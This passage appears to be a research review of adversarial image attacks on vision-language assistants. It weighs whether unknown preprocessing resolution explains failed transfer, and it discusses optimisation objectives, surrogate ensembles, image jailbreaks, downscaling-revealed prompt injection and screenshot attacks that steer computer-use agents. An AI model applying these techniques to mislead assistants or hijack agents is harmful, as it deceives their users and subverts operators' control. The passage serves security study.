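The method assumes that the service doesn't crop images and that it keeps square images square. It may give no answer if the service resizes at random or combines several scales. The full test used about 48,000 queries per configuration, but the pattern was visible with about 8,000, at a cost of $10 to $50. An attacker pays this once and can use the result for any number of images.

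### Comparison with the documentation

The companies have published some of the settings that Hu and colleagues describe as private, most clearly GPT-4o's fixed input size. OpenAI documented that "low" detail, which the experiments used unless stated otherwise, gives the model a 512 × 512 version of the image. Only the patch size was new. For "high" and "auto" detail, the evidence for a fixed 512-pixel input is weaker because the paper shows accuracy curves but no significance tests.

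| Model | Inferred by Hu and colleagues | Documented |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "low" detail | Fixed, 512 pixels, 16-pixel patches | 512 pixels, no patch size |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Dynamic, 16-pixel patches | Resized only above limits, 32-pixel patches |
| Claude 4.5 | Dynamic, 14-pixel patches | Resized only above limits, 28-pixel patches |

The documented patches for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 are twice as wide as the inferred ones. Both widths can be right if the encoder merges patches into larger tokens, as Qwen2-VL does. Claude's results support this explanation, because its accuracy also fell at 42 and 70 pixels. These are multiples of 14 but not of 28, so the 28-pixel grid alone can't explain those drops.

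Anthropic's current guide doesn't list Claude 3.7, but in October 2025 Anthropic wrote that it scaled down an image only if the image's longer side exceeded 1,568 pixels or the image used more than about 1,600 tokens. The test grids were far below those limits, which fits the inference that the pipeline is dynamic.

The GPT-4o result also suggests that the service enlarges small images at "low" detail. On a 448-pixel canvas, 16-pixel patches produce a period of 14 only if the service first enlarges the canvas to 512 pixels. Without enlargement, the period would have been 16, and the test found no evidence of that. GPT-4o therefore probably stretched a 224-pixel research image to more than twice its width at this setting. OpenAI's current statement that GPT-4o doesn't enlarge smaller images applies to "high" and "auto" detail.

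A user of OpenAI's developer forum reported a similar failure in a thread titled *GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.1 correctly described a black-and-white checkerboard aligned with the patches, while GPT-5.2 described the same image as completely black. This is a single example, but it suggests that patch alignment can affect more than counting.

### The transfer test

Hu and colleagues then used the inferred settings to attack GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. They took 1,000 images from a 2017 attack competition, each with a true class and a target class, and used three public encoders to compute perturbations with a budget of 8. An attack counted as a success only if a language model judged that the assistant's caption fitted the target class and not the true one.

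Their baseline used random crops and flips but no model of either service. The pipeline-aware attack had two aims, to fool one assistant and to leave the other unaffected. With π_A for the target's pipeline, π_B for the other assistant's, ℓ for the attack loss and a for a random crop or flip, it solves

minimise Σⱼ 𝔼ₐ[ ℓ(Fⱼ(a(π_A(x + δ)))) − α ℓ(Fⱼ(a(π_B(x + δ)))) ],

where α sets the weight of the second aim and equals 0.5. The results were:

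| Attack | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.5% | 13.5% |
| Aimed at GPT-4o, sparing Claude | 86.5% | 4.5% |
| Aimed at Claude, sparing GPT-4o | 62.5% | 18.5% |

With 1,000 images, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains of 8 points on GPT-4o and 5 on Claude. Each version also did better on its own target and worse on the other assistant, which a general change in attack strength wouldn't cause. Even so, the images aimed at Claude fooled GPT-4o more than three times as often as they fooled Claude.

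The gains don't show how much pipeline knowledge helps by itself, because the pipeline-aware attack both models the target's preprocessing and is designed to fail on the other assistant, while the baseline does neither. Setting α to zero would remove the second difference, but neither the main results nor the appendix includes that test.

The earlier two-pixel example shows why the missing test matters. The attacker's score was 6a − b if the service left the pixels alone and 2.5a + 2.5b if it averaged them, and each pixel could change by at most 8. Suppose one assistant averages the pixels and the other doesn't:

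| Target's processing | Aim | Best change | Score on target | Score on other assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages | Fool target | (8, 8) | 40 | 40 |
| Averages | Fool target, spare other | (−8, 8) | 0 | −56 |
| None | Fool target | (8, −8) | 56 | 0 |
| None | Fool target, spare other | (8, −8) | 56 | 0 |

The second aim ruins the attack on the assistant that averages without weakening it on the one that doesn't. It can never improve the best possible score under the target's pipeline, so the reported gains may understate the value of knowing the pipeline. But this reasoning applies to surrogate scores, and a better surrogate score doesn't always mean better transfer. The second aim might have changed the perturbation in a way that happened to improve transfer.

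That possibility is most serious for Claude. The competition supplied its images at 299 × 299 pixels. If Hu and colleagues uploaded them at that size, Claude's documented pipeline would have added a few blank pixels at two edges and left the rest unchanged. Modelling such a pipeline adds almost nothing to the baseline, so avoiding resizing damage would be unlikely to explain a gain of 5 points. The second aim, which pushes δ toward patterns that fail after enlargement to 512 pixels, would be a more likely cause. The paper doesn't specify the upload size or how it implemented Claude's pipeline, so this is a conjecture.

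A test with a deliberately wrong pipeline would also help show whether knowing the exact input size matters. If modelling a 448-pixel input raised success on GPT-4o as much as modelling the correct 512 pixels, the benefit would come from adding some resizing to the optimisation.

Improving how the perturbation is crafted can help more than knowing the pipeline. On GPT-4o, the baseline beat an older transfer attack, SSA-CWA, by 36 points, more than four times what the pipeline-aware version later added. On Claude, it beat SSA-CWA by only 4 points, about as much as the pipeline-aware version added. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also improved on Li and colleagues' attack against Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 by refining how the perturbation is crafted.

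### Where the pipeline matters more

Knowing the pipeline helps much more when an attack exploits one particular step. The attack in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* hides an instruction that a model can read only after the image is shrunk severely. It succeeded 58.8% of the time on average across four closed models, but success fell to 17.7% when the shrunken image was 128 pixels wide and to 5.6% at 336 pixels. An attacker who misjudged the final size would lose most of the effect.

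Pipeline knowledge can also be essential when the attacker has the model's weights but controls only an early stage of the input. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) alters a web page so that an agent reading a screenshot of it takes an action the attacker chose. The monitor's colour profile changes the page's pixel values before the agent captures them, and perturbations that ignored this conversion failed entirely. The successful attack used a neural network trained to imitate each monitor's colour profile and a differentiable version of the model's resizing step. Manufacturers' profiles are often public, so the attacker doesn't have to infer the colour conversion from the agent's answers.

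*MIP against Agent* (2025) describes a similar attack on agents that operate a computer. It perturbs about a seventh of the screen and includes the agent's resizing step in the optimisation. The attacker had full access to the open model Llama 3.2 Vision. Perturbations optimised for one request and one screenshot always worked on that pair. With new requests on the same screenshot, success ranged from 31% to 100%, but on new screenshots it fell to zero, even though the resizing step was the same. Perturbations optimised over 12 requests and 12 screenshots worked on every new combination in one desktop test when the model always chose its most likely output.

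The attack also weakened when the screen parser changed. This program draws numbered boxes around buttons and other elements before the model receives a screenshot. With a parser the attacker hadn't used during optimisation, success in the same test fell from 100% to 59%. The parser also supplies a written description of the screen, so the change to the image may explain only part of the drop.

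## Does unknown input resolution explain the failures reported against closed assistants?

Unknown input resolution probably doesn't explain most of the reported failures. It may explain a fair share of those on GPT-4o, but it seems to explain few of those on Claude.

The hypothesis is reasonable because attackers usually compute δ without knowing what size image the assistant's encoder will receive. Croft and colleagues showed in face-recognition tests that unfamiliar preprocessing can ruin an attack even when the model stays the same. Hu and colleagues blame distortion from preprocessing for poor transfer to closed assistants.

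If unknown input resolution explains the failures, most of them should disappear when the attacker knows the pipeline. They should become more common as the gap between the surrogate's input size and the target's grows, and they should be rare on open models, whose preprocessing is public.

Under this hypothesis, attacks fail because preprocessing damages the perturbation in a way the attacker can't plan for without knowing the input resolution. A service that blurs every upload might defeat even an attacker who knows exactly how it blurs them, and that failure wouldn't support the hypothesis.

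### Does knowing the pipeline remove the failures?

If an attack's success rate is s₀ without knowledge of the pipeline and s₁ with it, the share of failures that the knowledge removes is

(s₁ − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

In the transfer test by Hu and colleagues, attacks crafted without accounting for the preprocessing pipeline failed 21.5% of the time on GPT-4o and 86.5% on Claude 3.7. Accounting for the pipeline cut the failure rate by 8 percentage points on GPT-4o, a 37% reduction, and by 5 points on Claude, a 6% reduction. If we treat the success rates as independent samples of 1,000 images, the 95% ranges for these relative reductions are roughly 22% to 53% for GPT-4o and 2% to 10% for Claude.

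These ranges cover only sampling error, not the effect of the attack's second aim of failing on the other assistant, so knowing the pipeline could add more than 8 and 5 points. But for unknown preprocessing to explain even half of the failures on Claude, knowing the pipeline would have to add about 43 points instead of 5.

### Do failures grow with the mismatch in size?

Li and colleagues resized their test images to 224 × 224 pixels before attacking them. Zhao and colleagues, who developed the successor M-Attack-V2, followed the same protocol and ran the original attack, M-Attack, on newer models. If they also uploaded 224-pixel images, the results compare with the documented or inferred preprocessing as follows:

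| Model | Likely treatment of a 224-pixel image | M-Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Enlarged to 512 pixels at "low" detail, unclear otherwise | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 | Size unchanged | 37% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Size unchanged | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Size unchanged | 85% |

GPT-4o probably enlarges the image, yet it is the easiest model to fool. If Claude 3.7 uses 14-pixel patches, as Hu and colleagues inferred, it cuts a 224-pixel image into 256 patches, the same number as one of M-Attack's three surrogates. GPT-4o would cut its enlarged copy into 1,024. If unknown input resolution explained the failures, the attack should fail more often on GPT-4o, but it failed far more often on Claude.

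Success on Claude also rose from 37% to 85% between the two versions, although Anthropic documents no resizing of images this small for either. The encoders and the models that judged success changed too, so the table shows that other differences can outweigh a size mismatch, not that the mismatch is harmless.

Tests that keep the target fixed are more informative, but few exist. Wu and colleagues found that changing the size of the finished images they showed GPT-4V made little difference, though the service may have resized them all to the same size. Among open models, InternVL enlarges a 224-pixel image to fill a 448-pixel tile, but M-Attack-V2 succeeded on more than 90% of images against InternVL3.5-8B.

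### A narrower version of the hypothesis

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that scale might matter in a subtler way. They varied the pair of surrogate models used to compute the perturbations and kept the rest of the attack the same. DINOv2 is a family of image encoders trained without captions.

| Surrogate pair | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |
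| CLIP, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |

Changing the surrogates raised the attack success rate on Claude 3.7 from 5% to 70%, without any new knowledge of its preprocessing. Surrogates with 14-pixel patches did worst on Claude 3.7, even though Hu and colleagues inferred that Claude's patches are 14 pixels wide.

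The pattern looks different if the relevant unit is the token rather than the patch. Anthropic's documented visual tokens are 28 pixels wide, close to the patch width of the surrogates that worked best. If GPT-4o enlarges the image to 512 pixels and uses 16-pixel patches, each patch spans only 7 pixels of the uploaded image. GPT-4o was more vulnerable to the surrogates with smaller patches. Perhaps a surrogate works best when it divides the image about as coarsely as the target does.

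This is a conjecture based on two services and three patch sizes. The encoders may respond to different features regardless of patch size. Surrogates with 32-pixel patches also tend to produce coarser perturbations, which would better survive any undocumented smoothing.

Even if the conjecture is right, an attacker doesn't need to know the target's scale. M-Attack-V2, which uses a mixture of four CLIP surrogates with 14-, 16- and 32-pixel patches, succeeded on 99% of images against GPT-4o, 67% against Claude 3.7 and 97% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best pair of surrogates for each target scored 96%, 70% and 92%, respectively. With 100 images per test, the mixture did about as well as choosing the best pair in advance.

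### Are failures rare on open models?

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open models. These are images meant to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. The images worked on the models they were computed on but mostly failed on others, and computing one image on eight models at once didn't generally help.

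Differences in preprocessing are unlikely to explain why the images failed to transfer. Many of the models came from one suite and shared an image encoder, so they presumably also shared its input size and resizing method. Yet the images transferred no better between them than between models with different encoders. The two most similar models started from the same encoder, language model and connector (the small network that passes image features to the language model). They differed only in whether their developers trained the connector alone before training it with the language model, and the images didn't transfer between them either. Images did transfer between some near-copies of a model, but less well as one copy received more training.

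Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the optimiser too many values to adjust. Their images were 512 × 512 pixels, or 786,432 values, so the optimiser could find a perturbation that worked on eight models at once but not on a ninth. If so, the size at which the attacker computes the perturbation could matter even if every model receives it at the same size. Wu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for their better results at 180 pixels.

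The study shows that transfer can fail without a preprocessing mismatch, but it doesn't show how often this happens when the attacker only wants the model to misread a picture. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used this simpler kind of attack to make assistants report a turtle as a cannon. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, by Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, also uses it, and reports that misrecognition transfers more reliably than jailbreaks do.

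In their test with historical photographs, the attack succeeded 67.5% of the time on both Llama 4 Maverick, an open model, and GPT-5.4, a closed one. Failures were not rare on Llama even though its preprocessing code is public, but the attack didn't use that code.

### What do assistants report when an attack fails?

If preprocessing erased a perturbation, the assistant would describe the original picture. The answers to failed attacks can therefore show whether anything got through.

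Zhang and colleagues used photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each one toward each of the other nine, making 90 images. They used a standard iterative attack on public CLIP models, with a budget of 8, and asked four models to name the person:

| Model | Named the attacker's choice | Gave another answer or none | Named the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 62% | 16% |
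| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 60% | 4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 49% | 39% | 12% |
| Grok 4.2 | 54% | 41% | 4% |

By the strict measure, the attack on Gemini failed for 78% of images. Gemini recognised the real person in only 16% of images, so preprocessing can have completely erased the perturbation in at most about a fifth of the failures. For Llama and Grok, the limit is a tenth or less. These limits may be too low, because a model may fail to name some people even in unaltered photographs. Partial damage is harder to rule out, because a weakened perturbation might hide the real person's identity without suggesting someone else's.

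The historical-photograph test provides similar evidence about Claude. It used eight photographs of well-documented events, each perturbed toward the text "fake news". Six models were each asked five times whether each photograph was authentic. An attack succeeded if the model called the event fake. The average success rate was 37.5% on Claude Opus 4.6, 47.5% on Qwen 3.6 Plus, 97.5% on Grok 4.2 and 100% on Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

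For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the false answer at least once in five attempts. Most of the photographs that Claude judged correctly in one run therefore fooled it in another, so their perturbations had survived the service's preprocessing at least once. Unless the service preprocesses images at random, its encoder receives the same pixels each time, and the attack's failures on those photographs must have come from a later step, such as randomness in how the model writes its answer.

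The test shows that a standard attack designed without knowledge of the preprocessing pipeline can get through all six services, though not every time. It doesn't show how much stronger the attack would have been without preprocessing, and eight photographs are too few to rank the models reliably.

Li and colleagues also found that when three older attack methods failed, GPT-4o described the image in vague terms, such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 6% to 21% of cases, and Gemini 2.0 did so in 45% to 76%. In those cases, the perturbations apparently reached the encoder without conveying the attacker's goal.

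### Perturbations that lack useful detail

Li and colleagues conclude that the older attacks failed because their perturbations contained too little recognisable detail. Their method, M-Attack, repeatedly crops a random part of the image covering at least half its area, enlarges the crop to full size and matches it to the goal image. Against GPT-4o, three older methods succeeded on 2%, 9% and 42% of the same 100 images, while M-Attack succeeded on 95%. The service's preprocessing was the same for every method, so it can't by itself explain a gap of up to 93 points.

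Cropping and enlarging can be seen as a form of EOT, so it may have helped by preparing the perturbation for unknown resizing rather than by adding detail. That would support the resolution hypothesis. However, random shifts and rotations also gave decent results, which suggests that changes of scale aren't essential. Shifts would still prepare a perturbation for a different patch grid, so this comparison doesn't settle whether unknown resolution explains the failures.

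The direct evidence for missing detail is also limited. Li and colleagues observed that the pixel changes in failed perturbations were spread almost uniformly across the allowed range. But how often each value occurs doesn't show whether a perturbation resembles anything, because that depends on how the values are arranged.

Zhao and colleagues also found a weakness in M-Attack itself. Its gradients were almost unrelated from one crop to the next, even when the crops overlapped heavily. With the goal image fixed, the cosine similarity between two crops' gradients fell below 0.1 once the crops shared less than 80% of their combined area. They say this is partly because a small shift changes the contents of every patch.

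M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from K = 10 crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance σ² and the crop-specific parts have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is at most

σ²/K + ρσ²(K − 1)/K.

With no correlation, ten crops reduce the variance to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.1, they reduce it to 19%. The method also adds goal images similar to the original one and reuses gradients from earlier steps. The last column adds two surrogates that aren't CLIP models:

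| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, six surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 99% |

None of these versions models a service's pipeline. On GPT-6 Astra, the full set of changes reduced the failure rate from 60% to 27%, a 55% reduction. M-Attack-V2 also outperformed M-Attack on 1,000 image pairs, raising the success rate on that model from 28% to 53%.

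Against Claude 3.7, M-Attack succeeded on 35% of images when the model reasoned before answering, and M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 67% in a similar mode. Better-crafted perturbations thus removed about half of the failures, while knowing the preprocessing pipeline removed 6% in Hu and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the budgets and definitions of success differed, but probably not by enough to make pipeline knowledge the larger effect.

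Averaging over crops, like EOT, may help perturbations both transfer to other models and survive preprocessing. If so, preprocessing caused some of the failures that better crafting removed, and the attacker could fix them without learning the target's resolution.

### Differences inside the models

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the failed jailbreaks by differences in how models represent images internally. They start with a network

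f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ turns the input into H numbers and w weights those numbers to give the output. A second network can compute exactly the same function with rotated numbers, Q⁻¹φ(x), and matching weights, Qᵀw. Any change to the input affects both networks equally. But adding a change d to the internal numbers raises the first network's output by w · d and the second's by w · Qd.

For example, let w be (1, 0) and let Q turn every vector by 90 degrees. Adding (8, 0) to the internal numbers raises the first network's output by 8 and leaves the second's unchanged. If Q is a random rotation and d is the best attack on the first network, the average size of its effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) times its effect on the first, where H is the number of internal numbers. That is about 2.5% when H is 1,024, and the effect is equally likely to be in the right or wrong direction.

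Gupta and colleagues also trained ten copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. Changes to the pixels transferred between the copies, but changes to their internal representations mostly didn't. All ten took images of the same size, so preprocessing didn't cause the difference.

Gupta and colleagues argue that this argument does not predict that image perturbations will transfer, even though they are changes to pixels. They note that many vision-language models attach an image encoder to a language model through a connector, so the language model receives the image as a change to its internal representations, and each connector produces its own kind of change. In their measurements on 100 images, no two of the models they compared had similar representations just after the connector. When they altered those representations directly, bypassing the encoder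 and connector, the effects did transfer.

This explains failed jailbreaks better than failed recognition attacks. To make an assistant report a sports car, δ only has to make the assistant's encoder produce features like those of a sports car, which the connector is already trained to pass on. The attack can still fail if the target's encoder responds to different patterns than the surrogates' encoders do. The experiments with surrogate pairs suggest that this difference matters a great deal on Claude 3.7. Gupta and colleagues also studied only models with separate connectors, and some closed assistants may be built differently.

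Representation and resolution partly overlap as explanations, because enlarging a picture changes the features an encoder computes from it. Two copies of the same encoder can therefore produce different features if they receive the picture at different sizes.

### Text, refusals and scoring

Some reported failures have simpler causes than unknown input resolution, such as legible text, which can reveal an image's real content. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested. Perturbing the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not when the question directed the model to the text. Attacks on images of product packaging with prominent lettering needed a perturbation budget of 32 instead of 8.

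Refusals can also look like robustness. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify people in any photograph, so Zhang and colleagues left them out of the identity test. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have made both models look immune.

Strict scoring can also count an attack as a failure when its perturbation survived preprocessing. Hu and colleagues counted a caption as a failure if it mentioned both the real object and the attacker's, although such a caption would be evidence that the perturbation had survived.

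### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies pipeline knowledge and input size independently while keeping the images and surrogates the same. An open model would be the best place to start, because a researcher can change its input size and inspect what the encoder receives.

The researcher would compute one set of perturbations without any model of the target's preprocessing and another with the exact pipeline, leaving out the second aim that complicates Hu and colleagues' results. Each set would then go through the target at several input sizes, including the surrogates' own. These invented success rates show what two of the explanations predict:

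| Explanation and attacker's knowledge | Same size as surrogates | Different size |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, pipeline unknown | 90% | 40% |
| Resolution, pipeline known | 90% | 85% |
| Encoder differences, pipeline unknown | 40% | 40% |
| Encoder differences, pipeline known | 40% | 40% |

If unknown resolution causes the failures, knowing the resolution should help the attacker only when the sizes differ, and it should restore most of the lost success. If success stays low in both columns whether or not the attacker knows the resolution, something else causes the failures. If success falls when the sizes differ and knowing the resolution doesn't restore it, resizing is doing damage that the attacker can't avoid.

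Testing two more sets of perturbations, one made with random resizing and one with a deliberately wrong input size, would show whether the attacker needs to know the exact size.

The researcher should also run the processed images through the surrogates, to measure survival separately from transfer, and should test clean images at every size, since a model may recognise less in a small picture.

The test would need more images than most studies use. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference near a 50% success rate requires about 1,600 images per condition, or fewer if every condition uses the same images. With 100 images per condition and none shared between conditions, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, which is larger than the difference itself.
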